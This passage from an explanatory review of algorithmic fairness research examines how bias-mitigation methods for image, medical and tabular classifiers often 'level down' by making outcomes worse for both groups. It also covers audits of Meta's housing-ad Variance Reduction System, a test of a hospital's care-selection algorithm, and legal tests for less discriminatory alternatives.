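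### Image classifiers that got worse for both groups

Zietlow and colleagues retested seven methods on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities with labels such as "smiling" and "eyeglasses". The two groups were people annotators marked as male and everyone else. The researchers compared each method with an ordinary model of the same design and averaged the results over 13 labels. All seven methods lowered accuracy for the worse-served group, and six also lowered it for the better-served group. The table lists four of the methods, each below its own baseline, and gives figures for the better-served group first.

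| Model | Accuracy (%) | True positive rate (%) | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline 1 | 94.5 and 90.1 | 73.9 and 61.3 | 12.5 |
| Penalty on the gap | 94.4 and 87.9 | 56.1 and 52.3 | 3.8 |
| Baseline 2 | 93.9 and 91.4 | 80.9 and 72.9 | 8.0 |
| FairMixup | 90.4 and 86.4 | 47.9 and 44.3 | 3.6 |
| Baseline 3 | 93.7 and 89.5 | 72.3 and 57.1 | 15.2 |
| Weighting | 93.4 and 89.1 | 67.4 and 59.7 | 7.7 |
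| Domain-independent training | 93.0 and 88.9 | 75.6 and 66.1 | 9.6 |

FairMixup, which trains on blends of images from the two groups, more than halved the gap, but the true positive rate fell by about 30 percentage points in both groups. The penalty also closed most of the gap by lowering the rate in both groups, and the accuracy gap, which it didn't cover, widened from 4.3 to 6.6 points.

The last two methods are harder to judge. Both lowered accuracy for both groups, but weighting raised the true positive rate for the worse-served group and lowered it for the other. Domain-independent training, which gives each group its own final layer in a shared network, raised the rate for both groups.

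### Why a parity constraint may have nothing to correct

Zietlow and colleagues explain these losses by splitting a group's error on new cases into three parts. Noise, $N$, comes from labels that disagree about the same image. Bias, $B$, comes from a model's systematic inability to fit the data. Variance, $V$, comes from accidents of the particular training sample. The gap between two groups is then

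$$\big|(N_A+B_A+V_A)-(N_B+B_B+V_B)\big|.$$

A low-capacity model, such as a linear classifier, makes many mistakes even on its training data. Noise and bias are then much larger than variance, so most of the gap between groups is visible during training, and a fairness constraint can shift errors from one group to the other.

A large image network can fit its training data almost perfectly, so its bias is close to zero. Measured noise is also close to zero, because most image datasets keep only one label per image. The remaining gap between the groups is about $|V_A-V_B|$, and it appears only on new images. On the training images, the model makes almost no errors in either group, so it already has parity and there is no gap for the constraint to correct.

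Yet these methods do shrink the gap on new images. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that the methods shrink it by making the model worse at its task. A model that guesses at random has parity between groups, so anything that degrades a model can move it toward parity. A penalty might degrade the model by adding noise to training, although the researchers did not test this directly.

If variance is the problem, more varied training data should help. Zietlow and colleagues used an image generator to blend photographs with the same label, then added the blended images to the training data for whichever group was doing worst on held-out data. This raised accuracy for the worse-served group slightly, from 90.1% to 90.4%, and barely changed it for the other group. No other approach they tested raised the lower of the two accuracies, but the worse-served group's true positive rate fell from 61.3%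 to 59.8%. The method had a larger effect when they divided people into four groups by sex and true label. With the full training set, accuracy in the worst of the four groups rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%.

### Chest X-rays

The same pattern appeared in medical images, where losing accuracy can do more harm than it does in recognising eyeglasses. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) compared ordinary training with nine other methods on two large collections of X-rays. The models predicted whether an image showed a collapsed lung, a fracture or no abnormality, and the groups were defined by ethnicity, sex or age. The main measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one.

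Three of the methods try to improve results for the worst-served group directly, but none did significantly better than balancing the training data so that every group appeared equally often. Four others aim at equalized odds. For three of these, Zhang and colleagues gradually increased the weight on a fairness penalty and recorded the results for each ethnic group. No weight improved the AUC for any group, and any rise in the true positive rate came with more false positives. A large enough weight closed the gaps between groups, but it also lowered the AUC for every group and made the predicted probabilities less reliable.

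The labels behind this result came from a program that reads radiologists' written reports. A radiologist on the team checked 1,200 reports that the program had labelled as showing no abnormality and agreed with only 64.1% of the labels. Agreement was lowest for the oldest patients, for whom the models also appeared to perform worst. Part of the gap between age groups may therefore come from wrong labels, and closing that part wouldn't improve anyone's diagnosis.

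### Groups defined by several attributes

A model can be fair to women and to older people and still perform poorly for older women. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023) tested four mitigation methods on groups defined by up to four attributes, using face images, tweets and written answers to psychological questions.

A gap metric can improve even when both the best-served and worst-served groups do worse, as one result on CelebA shows. An ordinary model had a false positive rate of 8% in the best-served group and 36% in the worst-served. Under FairGrad, which adjusts the groups' weights during training, the rates were 14% and 39%. Differential fairness, a common metric, takes the logarithm of the ratio between the groups' rates of correct answers. It went from $\ln(0.92/0.64)\approx0.36$ to $\ln(0.86/0.61)\approx0.34$, which counts as an improvement. Overall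 performance may barely reflect such losses, because when there are many groups, most people belong to neither the best-served nor the worst-served.

Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that most of the methods level down, but they count any method that leaves either the best-served or the worst-served group worse off than the ordinary model does. Three of the four methods met that definition on CelebA, though only FairGrad hurt both groups. On a task about anxiety, three methods hurt both groups. Those three also widened the gap between groups, as measured by differential fairness.

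The mitigation methods helped less as the groups became smaller. With one attribute on CelebA, the best method beat the ordinary model by 26 percentage points on the worst-served group. With four attributes, each group had fewer training examples, and only one method beat the ordinary model, by 3 points. This fits the idea that variance limits what a constraint can do.

Maheshwari and colleagues propose a new score to detect levelling down. It averages the worst group's error with the ratio of the best group's error to the worst group's, and a lower score is supposed to be fairer. But that ratio rises as the groups become more equal, so the score can hide harm to the worst-served group. On the anxiety task, one method raised that group's false positive rate from 50% to 61%, while the score barely changed, from 0.55 to 0.56. Reporting the two error rates directly would have been clearer.

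### Forty-four tabular tasks

Lenders, courts and insurers mostly use tabular data: rows of recorded facts such as age, occupation and past payments. Chen and colleagues tested eight methods on such data and found a different pattern. They used five datasets, on income, reoffending, credit, bank deposits and healthcare needs, and trained four kinds of model, from logistic regression to a small neural network. This gave 44 tasks, 32 with one sensitive attribute and 12 with two. They ran each method 20 times on each task. They called a group privileged if the original model tended to favour it.

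Averaged over the 32 single-attribute tasks, the results for four of the methods were as follows:

| Method | True positive rate, privileged | True positive rate, unprivileged | False positive rate, privileged | False positive rate, unprivileged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 60.5% | 33.4% | 22.9% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 65.4% | 64.9% | 33.4% | 23.5% |
| Reweighting | 64.6% | 66.1% | 29.1% | 26.7% |
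| Equalized odds processing | 66.0% | 63.1% | 32.3% | 28.7% |
| FairSMOTE | 66.9% | 68.7% | 29.9% | 27.9% |

FairSMOTE adds synthetic examples to balance the data and removes labels it classifies as biased. Under all four methods, the unprivileged group's true positive rate rose and the privileged group's fell. Under reweighting and FairSMOTE, the unprivileged group ended with a slightly higher rate on average than the privileged group.

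Chen and colleagues also measured how consistent the changes were, using a statistic called Cliff's delta. It is the chance that a random run with the method gives a higher rate than a random run without it, minus the chance that it gives a lower one. They call an effect large if the statistic is at least 0.428 in size. The share of tasks with a large effect varied by method:

| Large effect | Selection rate | True positive rate |
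|---|---|---|
| Increase for the unprivileged group | 37.5–84.4% of tasks | 21.9–87.5% of tasks |
| Decrease for the privileged group | 31.3–62.5% of tasks | 25.0–62.5% of tasks |

A "large" effect in this sense is consistent but may be small in percentage points. A method called FairMask had a large negative effect on the privileged group's selection rate in 31.3% of tasks, but lowered it by only 1.5 points on average.

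Chen and colleagues describe the pattern as zero-sum, but they count the changes in each group separately, so their counts don't show how often one group's gain accompanied the other's loss. Across 256 combinations of method and task, the selection rate fell significantly for the privileged group in 133 and rose significantly for the unprivileged group in 164. The two changes coincided in at least 41 combinations and at most 133. The unprivileged group's rate fell in only 8, so both groups lost in at most 8. But its rate showed no significant change in another 84, so as many as 92 combinations could have been levelling down in the strict sense, where the privileged group's rate falls and the unprivileged group's doesn't rise significantly.

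The pattern was similar with two sensitive attributes. The most privileged of the four groups lost selections in 41 of 84 combinations, and the least privileged gained selections in 57.

#### Leaving the privileged group's predictions alone

Chen and colleagues then asked whether the privileged group had to lose anything. They used MirrorFair, which combines the predictions of a model trained on the original data and one trained on a counterfactual version of it. They applied it only to the unprivileged group and kept the original predictions for the privileged group.

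Compared with using MirrorFair on everyone, this raised the privileged group's selection rate in 19 of 32 tasks and lowered it in one. The unprivileged group's rate did not change significantly in 31 tasks. Accuracy did not change significantly in 28 tasks, improved in two and worsened in two. Yet the gap in selection rates grew significantly in 16 tasks and shrank in one. Chen and colleagues call the change a Pareto improvement and criticise gap metrics for penalising it.

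The new version raised the overall selection rate 3.3 points above the original model's, compared with 2.3 points for ordinary MirrorFair. A lender with enough money could approve the additional people, but a college with a fixed number of places could not admit them. The method also requires data on each person's group when it makes a decision, which the law may forbid.

### Is being selected a benefit?

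The claim of a Pareto improvement depends on counting every positive prediction, even a wrong one, as good for the person who gets it. Chen and colleagues defend this by arguing that a positive is the favourable outcome in all five datasets. That is plausible for reoffending, where a defendant benefits from a prediction of "will not reoffend" even if it is mistaken. It is less plausible for bank deposits, where a positive prediction probably leads to a sales call, or for the income dataset, which has no decision attached to it.

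For credit, the conclusion can even reverse. Suppose each group contains 1,000 people who would repay a loan and 1,000 who would default, and reweighting changes their approvals by the averages in the table above. Suppose also that a repaid loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and a default lowers it by 150, as in Liu and colleagues' simulations.

| Group | Change in repaid loans | Change in defaults | Total change in credit scores |
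|---|---|---|---|
| Unprivileged | +56 | +38 | −1,500 points |
| Privileged | −58 | −43 | +2,100 points |

The unprivileged group gained and the privileged group lost in selection rates, but the reverse happened with credit scores. The figures are averages over five unrelated datasets, so they don't predict what would happen at a real lender. Still, readers can calculate the effect on credit scores from a study that reports true and false positive rates separately, but not from one that reports only selection rates.

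### The NH-Fair benchmark

A method's effect also depends on how good the original model was. Tan and colleagues designed NH-Fair, published in February 2026, to compare methods against a strong original model. It covers seven image datasets: four of people, two of skin lesions and one of birds, which tests whether models rely on the background. They tested 13 methods and typically tried 100 to 200 training settings for each method on each dataset. They judged the models by accuracy, or by AUC for the two medical datasets.

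The procedure has two stages. In the first, the researchers train many ordinary models and record each one's accuracy for the two groups. They find the highest accuracy that any of the models reached for each group, and call this pair of figures the utopia point. The baseline is the model closest to it. If $a_g$ is a model's accuracy on group $g$ and $a_g^*$ the best that any candidate achieved, the procedure minimises

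$$\sqrt{(a_A^*-a_A)^2+(a_B^*-a_B)^2}.$$

If the hospital's five options were the candidates and misses were the measure, the utopia point would be 4 misses in group A and 15 in group B. Option S is 3 misses from this point, R is 5 and the original model is about 7.8, so S would be the baseline, even though it has a wider gap than R.

In the second stage, the researchers compare models from each mitigation method with the baseline and sort them into four zones:

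| Zone | Better-served group | Worse-served group | Model they select |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Gains | Gains | Smallest gap |
| Sub-optimal | Loses | Gains | Smallest gap |
| Degradation | Loses | Loses | Closest to the baseline |
| Unwanted | Gains | Loses | None |

They look for a model in the optimal zone first, then the sub-optimal zone, then the degradation zone. Only the optimal zone meets the no-harm condition. Compared with the hospital's original model, Q would be sub-optimal, and P would fall on the border between sub-optimal and degradation because group B neither gains nor loses.

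#### How often mitigation beat a well-tuned model

Tan and colleagues selected models on validation data and then checked their zones on separate test data. One of the 13 methods, RandAugment, is a general technique for varying the training images rather than a fairness method. The other 12 produced 83 test results, with one missing because a method couldn't handle one dataset. Of the 83, 22 (27%) were better than the baseline for both groups, and 39 (47%) were worse for both. Another 9 were trade-offs that helped the worse-served group, and 13 helped only the better-served group.

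Some apparent successes disappeared on new data. Deep feature reweighting, which retrains the last layer of a network on data balanced between groups, was in the optimal zone on all seven validation sets but on only two of the test sets. Judged on validation data alone, it would have counted as a Pareto improvement in all seven cases.

Methods that penalise a gap produced some of the clearest examples of levelling down. On CelebA, gap regularization narrowed the accuracy gap from 6.8 to 5.9 points and greatly improved demographic parity and equalized odds. But accuracy fell in both groups, from 83.8% to 83.2% in the worse-served group and from about 90.5% to 89.1% in the other.

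Ordinary training choices can affect the accuracy gap as much as a fairness method does. On a dataset about whether a person's face is visible, an ordinary model's accuracy gap ranged from 4.2 to 6.8 points depending on the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a network during training. A researcher who used one optimiser for the baseline and a better one for the new method could mistake the optimiser's effect for a gain in fairness.

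#### Data augmentation

RandAugment randomly alters the training images, for example by shifting or rotating them, and doesn't use group labels. It was the only method in the optimal zone on all seven test sets. This supports Zietlow and colleagues' argument that more varied data can help where parity constraints fail.

The gains were modest. In ethnicity classification, with men and women as the groups, accuracy for the worse-served group rose from 66.3% to 67.7%. On CelebA it rose by only 0.1 points, less than the baseline varied between runs, and on one of the skin datasets the average didn't change.

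Tan and colleagues say that augmentation also improves parity. RandAugment improved demographic parity on five of the seven datasets and equalized odds on four, but it widened the accuracy gap on five. Its effect on accuracy therefore usually resembled option S, since both groups gained and the gap between them grew slightly. An audit based on the accuracy gap would have rejected RandAugment, the most reliable method in the benchmark, on most of the datasets.

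#### Large vision-language models

Tan and colleagues also tested models that answer written questions about images, without training them for the tasks. These models learned from far more varied data than the specialised classifiers, which might make them fairer. The largest version in each of four model families judged a person's gender from a photograph with about 97% accuracy, compared with 93% for the specialised baseline. Accuracy was also higher for the worse-served racial group.

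All four did worse than the baseline for the worse-served group when judging whether someone has wavy hair. Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, had a smaller accuracy gap than the baseline (4.5 points against 6.8), but was only 72% accurate for the worse-served group, compared with 84% for the baseline.

Larger models didn't reliably have smaller gaps. The average gap grew from 3.9 points in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA to 7.3 in the 34-billion-parameter version, although the worse-served group's accuracy rose slightly. In Gemma 3, the gap shrank from 10.5 points in the smallest version to 3.2 in the largest. These models date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones may behave differently.

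### Why image and tabular studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because the researchers measured different things. The image studies mostly report accuracy or AUC for each group, while Chen and colleagues use selection rates and true positive rates. In true positive rates, Zietlow and colleagues' weighted model shows the same pattern as the tabular methods, with a gain for the worse-served group and a loss for the other, but it is less accurate for both groups.

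The tabular methods can also be judged by balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the share of negatives that a model gets right. By this measure, equalized odds processing made predictions about 1.6 points worse for each group, but adversarial debiasing, reweighting and FairSMOTE still helped the unprivileged group by 0.9 to 1.9 points. The choice of measure therefore can't explain the whole disagreement.

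Chen and colleagues favour model capacity as the explanation. Their mitigated models still made errors on 9% of the training data on average, and the groups' selection rates moved in the same directions on training and test data. Zietlow and colleagues' account predicts this for models that can't fit all their training data. But Maheshwari and colleagues trained only a small network on top of fixed image and text features, and their methods often failed to help the worst-served group. Small groups and noisy labels may cause similar failures even without a very large model.

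Tabular and image models also differ in their access to group labels. Tabular data often records a person's sex, race or age, so a model can use these attributes directly, and theory predicts that attribute-aware models will close a gap in selection rates by raising one group's rate and lowering the other's. Most of the image methods use group labels only during training, but a network can often infer a person's group from the picture. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that levelling down doesn't occur when a model isn't expressive enough to treat groups differently, but large image networks usually are expressive enough.

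Chen and colleagues also took the settings for most of their baseline models from earlier studies, while Tan and colleagues searched for strong settings. This difference could make the tabular results look better than they should, but it doesn't easily explain why the privileged group ended up worse off.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

The existing studies change the type of data, the model, the methods and the measure all at once. To separate the causes, researchers would have to vary one factor at a time on the same people and tasks. They could train a small and a large model on each dataset, with and without group membership as an input, and compare every method with both a default baseline and a carefully tuned one. This gives eight conditions per method and dataset, and each explanation predicts a different result:

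| Suspected cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Size of the model | Gains for the worse-served group disappear as training error approaches zero, in tables as well as images |
| Access to group labels | Whether the model receives group membership | Losses for both groups become rarer when it does |
| Baseline tuning | Number of settings tried for the ordinary model | Gains shrink as the baseline improves |
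| Outcome measured | Nothing, since the same predictions can be scored in several ways | The zone changes with the measure |

Image models would need a further check, because a network that isn't given a person's group may still infer it. Researchers could test for this by measuring how well another model predicts the group from the network's internal features. They should also vary the number of training examples from the worse-served group, since a small sample can raise variance in a model of any size.

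Every method should be tuned over as many settings as the baseline, and the final comparison should use new cases and several training runs. For each run, researchers should report misses and false alarms in every group, so that readers can see which groups gained and lost together and weigh the two kinds of error for themselves.

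## Tests on deployed systems: housing advertisements and hospital care

Researchers can rarely run an experiment like that on a system already in use, because a company controls the model and decides what outsiders may see. But they have tested two such systems closely. The first chooses which users of Facebook and Meta's other platforms see housing advertisements, and Meta changed it under a legal settlement to make the audiences more balanced. The second chose patients for extra care at a large American hospital.

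### How Meta decides who sees an ad

An advertiser gives Meta a budget and a description of the users it wants to reach. Each time one of those users could see an ad, Meta runs an automatic auction among the ads aimed at that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for the score that decides the winner:

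$$\text{total value}=\text{bid}\times\text{estimated action rate}+\text{quality score}$$

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to click on the ad or do something else the advertiser wants. Meta usually also sets the bid on the advertiser's behalf.

Action rates differ between users, so an ad can reach mostly one group even when the advertiser targets everyone. Suppose the bid is \$5, the quality score is \$0.02, and Meta predicts that 2% of women and 1% of men will click. The ad's total value is then 12 cents for a woman and 7 cents for a man, so it wins more of the auctions for women.

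According to Next TV's *Meta's Targeted Ad System Now Under Court Oversight*, the Biden administration alleged that Meta's algorithms relied on users' race, sex and age to judge whether housing ads were relevant to them. Under a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department, Meta built the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which adjusts bids while an ad is running. In the example, Meta could raise the ad's value to 12 cents by doubling the bid for men, or lower it to 7 cents by halving the bid for women. Both changes remove the difference, but halving the bid for women only makes the ad lose auctions it used to win.

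The real system works less directly. A machine-learning module receives the latest measurement of the ad's audience and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's sex or race, and uses them to raise or lower the bid.

### The variance formula and its targets

The settlement's gap metric compares the people who saw an ad with the people who could have seen it. An impression is one showing of an ad to one user. Let $E_g$ be the number of impressions, from all advertisers, that users in group $g$ received over the last 30 days, counting only users who fit the ad's targeting. Let $D_g$ be the number of impressions of this particular ad that went to group $g$. The variance is

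$$V=\frac12\sum_g\left|\frac{E_g}{\sum_k E_k}-\frac{D_g}{\sum_k D_k}\right|.$$

This isn't the variance of statistics. If men and women each account for half of the eligible impressions, but 40% of the ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women, then

$$V=\tfrac12\big(|0.5-0.4|+|0.5-0.6|\big)=0.1.$$

Meta would have to move 10% of the ad's impressions from women to men to match the eligible audience. Variance is zero when $D_g/E_g$ is the same for every group, so that the ad makes up an equal share of the ads each group sees. The metric is therefore a version of demographic parity that counts impressions instead of selections.

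Meta calculates variance separately for gender, which users report themselves, and for race, which it estimates from surnames and zip codes. The settlement sets the percentage of housing ads that must stay within each limit:

| Size of ad | Race, 5% limit | Race, 10% limit | Gender, 5% limit | Gender, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 impressions | 61.0% | 81.0% | 84.5% | 91.7% |
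| At least 300 impressions | 56.8% | 80.1% | 78.3% | 90.2% |

### Meeting the targets with a smaller audience

The formula uses only shares, so halving every group's impressions would leave the variance unchanged. Meta could bring the ad in the example to zero variance in three ways:

| | Women | Men | Total impressions | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 720 | 480 | 1,200 | 10% |
| Show it to men more often | 720 | 720 | 1,440 | 0 |
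| Move impressions from women to men | 600 | 600 | 1,200 | 0 |
| Show it to women less often | 480 | 480 | 960 | 0 |

The last option is levelling down, and it counts towards the targets as much as the others do. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could require VRS not to reduce an ad's total impressions. That would rule out the last option but still allow the third, in which women lose 120 impressions. A no-harm condition would need a minimum number of impressions for each group.

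Impressions also differ from reach, the number of different people who see an ad. If Meta showed an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each gender would receive half of the impressions, and the variance could be zero.

Meta can also choose which ads miss the limits. At least 81% of ads with 1,000 or more impressions must have a variance by race of at most 10%, so up to 19% may exceed it. Each ad counts equally, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million. Imana and colleagues examined records of about 33,000 American political ads from 2024, with 1.3 billion impressions in total. The 19% of ads with the most impressions accounted for 78.9% of that total. If housing ads follow the same pattern, Meta could meet the target without changing most of what users see. The calculation concerns what the settlement permits, and Imana and colleagues don't claim that Meta did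 this.

### Thirty-six pairs of ads

Imana and colleagues tested VRS in practice by buying two copies of each ad, with the same budget and targeting, and labelling only one of them as a housing ad, which switches VRS on. Meta may reject housing ads that lack the label, so the researchers instead advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They expected Meta to show the hair product ad mostly to Black women and the golf ad mostly to white men.

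The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records. Each list had 30,000 people, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of an ad's viewers. For the tests on race, the researchers therefore listed only Black voters from some parts of the state and only white voters from others, then inferred viewers' race from where the ad appeared. Each copy ran for 24 hours with a budget of \$20 and averaged about 1,500 impressions. With six ads, two attributes and three audiences for each combination, there were 36 pairs.

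VRS did reduce variance by race. In the 18 pairs that tested race, variance was above 10% in every pair without VRS, but with VRS it fell below 10% in every pair and below 5% in 15. Variance by gender was already below 5% without VRS in 15 of 18 pairs, so there was less to correct.

These figures depend on an estimate of the eligible audience, whose true composition only Meta knows. Imana and colleagues used the average audience of their own VRS ads, which was 42% Black and 45% male. This is partly circular, since VRS ads must on average be close to their own average. But a separate check supports the estimate, as the listed voters Meta could match to accounts were about 43% Black and 45% male.

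VRS also reduced reach by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.0%. These are largely the same effect, because reaching fewer people on a fixed budget costs more per person. To keep the two copies of an ad from competing with each other, the study had to show them to different audiences, so differences in competition from other advertisers may have affected individual pairs. The design also can't separate the effect of VRS from that of anything else Meta does differently with ads labelled as housing.

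Imana and colleagues looked at the hair-product ad group by group, in three pairs for race and three for gender. In four of the six pairs, both groups saw less of the ad under VRS. In a fifth, one group lost a lot of exposure without a matching gain for the other. This is levelling down in a deployed system, although the evidence is only six small pairs for one product.

Meta has voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads, for which the settlement sets no targets. When the researchers labelled the hair-product ad as housing, 43–44% of its impressions went to Black users. With a credit or employment label, the share was 55–60%, close to the 60–65% without VRS, and variance stayed above 10%. VRS therefore seems to have much less effect on ads that have no target.

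### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues then tested a simpler method. They divided \$20 equally among four campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and compared the combined results with a single \$20 campaign under VRS. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons using the same six ads, the split campaigns reached more people in each measured group, at a lower cost per person.

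Splitting the budget was usually a Pareto improvement on VRS when measured by reach, so balancing the audience didn't require levelling down. But the comparison was with VRS rather than an ordinary ad, so it doesn't establish that splitting meets the no-harm condition. Women who saw the hair-product ad because Meta predicted they would click might still see it less often when the budget is split.

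Equal budgets also don't guarantee equal impressions, since some groups cost more to reach. Most advertisers don't know the race of their audience, but Meta could split the audience using the estimates it already makes for VRS. With two genders and the settlement's four racial categories, each ad would need eight campaigns. Assigning budgets by race would use race more openly than VRS does, which could create new legal problems.

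### What an outside audit can't see

Buyers of test ads see only what any advertiser sees. Meta doesn't tell them the bids, the size of VRS's adjustments or the cost of each user, and they can't check Meta's figures for the eligible audience.

The settlement's official reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, gets different information but not much more. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, subject to the Justice Department's consent. Every four months, Meta sends Guidehouse the number of impressions by group for each housing ad with at least 300 impressions, and the firm recalculates the variance and coverage. It runs no test ads, gets no information about costs and has little means of checking Meta's counts. It could, as Imana and colleagues recommend, compare large ads with small ones to see whether Meta applies VRS selectively.

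Meta adds random noise to the counts to protect users' privacy and hasn't said how much. If an outside test disagreed with Meta's figures, the noise might be the reason. Neither kind of audit follows users after they see an ad, so these tests can't show whether VRS helped anyone find a home.

### The hospital's algorithm

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that a large academic hospital used to find patients for a care programme for people with complex needs. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital automatically enrolled those in the top 3%. The score predicted how much a patient's care would cost, which is a poor guide to need if one group gets less care for the same illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues found that an algorithm trained to predict health needs would choose more equal proportions of Black and white patients.

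Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, used this case to develop a statistical test. They wanted to know whether another algorithm could be fairer and more accurate for both groups, and how sure an investigator could be of the answer. The data covered 48,784 patients, 5,582 of them Black and the rest white, and included 149 pieces of information about each patient, such as age, past illnesses, past costs and test results. The hospital's algorithm didn't use race, so the alternatives didn't either.

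Let $Y$ be the number of chronic illnesses a patient has in the following year. Auerbach and colleagues measure an algorithm's accuracy for group $g$ by how sick its enrolled patients are:

$$U_g(a)=\mathbb E\big[Y\mid a\text{ enrols the patient},\;G=g\big]$$

Unfairness is the difference between the two groups, $|U_A(a)-U_B(a)|$. If enrolled Black patients are sicker than enrolled white patients, Black patients may have had to be sicker to get in. An alternative $a_1$ improves on the hospital's algorithm $a_0$ by given margins if

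$$\frac{U_A(a_1)}{U_A(a_0)}>1+\Delta_A,\qquad\frac{U_B(a_1)}{U_B(a_0)}>1+\Delta_B,\qquad\frac{|U_A(a_1)-U_B(a_1)|}{|U_A(a_0)-U_B(a_0)|}<1-\Delta_f.$$

When all three margins are zero, this is a strict version of fairness-accuracy dominance. The method also works when accuracy and fairness are measured with different measures.

### How the test works

The test starts from the assumption that no such alternative exists and looks for evidence against it.

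1. Randomly split the patients into two halves.
2. Use the first half to find a candidate. Auerbach and colleagues trained models to predict the number of illnesses and enrolled patients with scores in the top 3%.
3. Compare the candidate with the hospital's algorithm on the second half, separately for each group's accuracy and for the gap. To estimate how much each difference could vary by chance, draw new samples from the second half, with replacement, thousands of times. This technique is called the bootstrap.
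4. Calculate a p-value for each of the three comparisons. A low p-value means that so large an improvement would be unlikely if the candidate weren't really better. Keep the highest of the three, because the candidate has to improve on every count.
5. Repeat the whole process with new splits, seven times in this case, and take the median of the seven p-values.
6. Conclude that an improvement exists if the median is below half the usual standard, which means below 0.025 instead of 0.05.

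If the test used only one split, an investigator who wanted to find discrimination could try many splits and report the one with the lowest p-value. If ten splits gave independent p-values, the chance that at least one would wrongly fall below 0.05 would be $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. The real risk is lower because splits of the same data are related. Auerbach and colleagues prove that the median of enough splits is harder to manipulate than a single result, and seven splits are enough when the results are independent and the standard is 5%.

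The stricter cut-off of 0.025 compensates for combining results from several splits. If no improvement exists, each split has at most a 2.5% chance of giving a p-value below 0.025, so on average at most 2.5% of splits do. The chance that at least half of the splits do is therefore at most 5%, because a higher chance would raise the average above 2.5%.

The proof covers an investigator who repeats the same procedure, but not one who tries many ways of finding candidates and reports only the most successful.

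### A large improvement, by one measure

Three ways of building a candidate gave similar results. These are the averages over the seven splits for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees:

| Average illnesses among enrolled patients | Hospital's algorithm | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 6.54 | 7.60 |
| White patients | 5.13 | 7.35 |
| Gap | 1.41 | 0.25 |

The median p-value was 0.0001, far below the cut-off. Auerbach and colleagues also tested how large an improvement the data could support. They could establish a 64% reduction in the gap with no loss of accuracy for either group, or a 9% gain in accuracy for both groups with no increase in the gap. These figures are smaller than the averages in the table because they allow for chance.

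A higher average doesn't necessarily mean a group is better off. Under the hospital's algorithm, Black patients had the higher "accuracy" even though they seemed to face the higher bar for enrolment. If an algorithm enrolled 100 Black patients and then kept only the sickest 50, accuracy for Black patients would rise while 50 of them lost their places. The programme's size is also fixed, so every newly enrolled patient takes someone else's place. The candidate algorithm gives places to sicker people in both groups, which is a good reason to prefer it, but it isn't a Pareto improvement for individual patients.

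The result also depends on what the programme is for. When Auerbach and colleagues measured accuracy by the enrolled patients' health costs instead, and kept the same measure of fairness, they couldn't show that any alternative improved on the hospital's algorithm. A hospital that ran the programme to save money might consider cost the right measure. Failing to find an improvement doesn't prove that none exists, because there may be too little data or the search may have missed a better model.

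*Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Liu and Molinari, 2024) presents a related method that estimates the whole frontier from a sample. An investigator can use it to test whether an existing algorithm is on the frontier, or to estimate how far the algorithm is from the frontier's fairest point. But according to Auerbach and colleagues, the method doesn't handle limits such as the hospital's 3% cap.

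### Less discriminatory alternatives in law

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a policy that harms one group more than another without good justification, whatever the intention. A disparate impact case typically has three steps:

1. The person complaining shows that the policy affects a protected group worse than others.
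2. The organisation shows that the policy serves a legitimate need, such as predicting which borrowers will default.
3. The person complaining can still win by showing that another policy would meet that need equally well with less disparity.

Auerbach and colleagues designed their test for the third step. If the hospital had argued that it needed its algorithm to find the sickest patients, the test would have given a regulator strong evidence against that defence.

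The third step protects the organisation from loss, but it doesn't protect the better-served group. Suppose a lender approves 500 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 400 of 1,000 from group B. It could close the gap by rejecting 100 more people from group A. If 50 of them would have repaid and 50 would have defaulted, the lender's accuracy wouldn't change. When accuracy is the lender's only legitimate need, the new policy counts as a less discriminatory alternative, although nobody in group B gains. Auerbach and colleagues' test is stricter because accuracy must rise for both groups, but an algorithm that gives one group fewer places can also pass it.

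### How far a search can go

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) examines what less discriminatory models a company or a complainant can realistically find. Developers can often build many models that are about equally accurate but make different predictions about particular people. Some usually have smaller gaps than others, so a company can look for one of those before deployment.

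Good results on existing data don't prove that an alternative is good. Laufer and colleagues describe an absurd rule that selects exactly the people in the development data who turned out to be qualified, and everyone who applied later. The rule has perfect accuracy on the development data and no gap in selection rates among later applicants, but it would be useless to a lender. Less obvious versions of this problem arise whenever a complex model memorises its data. The problem is worse in court, where both sides may have seen all the data, leaving no unseen data for testing the alternative.

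Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that a court could reasonably expect to be at least as accurate on new cases, with a significantly smaller gap. Applying this definition requires judgement, for example about whether a complainant's neural network will work as well on new applicants as the company's simpler model. It also raises the question of whether to use data from after deployment. Suppose a company had two models that looked the same during development and picked one at random. If the other later proved fairer, a complainant could present it as the alternative, although the company could not have known this when it chose. Using only data from before deployment is fairer when judging the company's past conduct, but using all the data gives a better idea of which model to use next.

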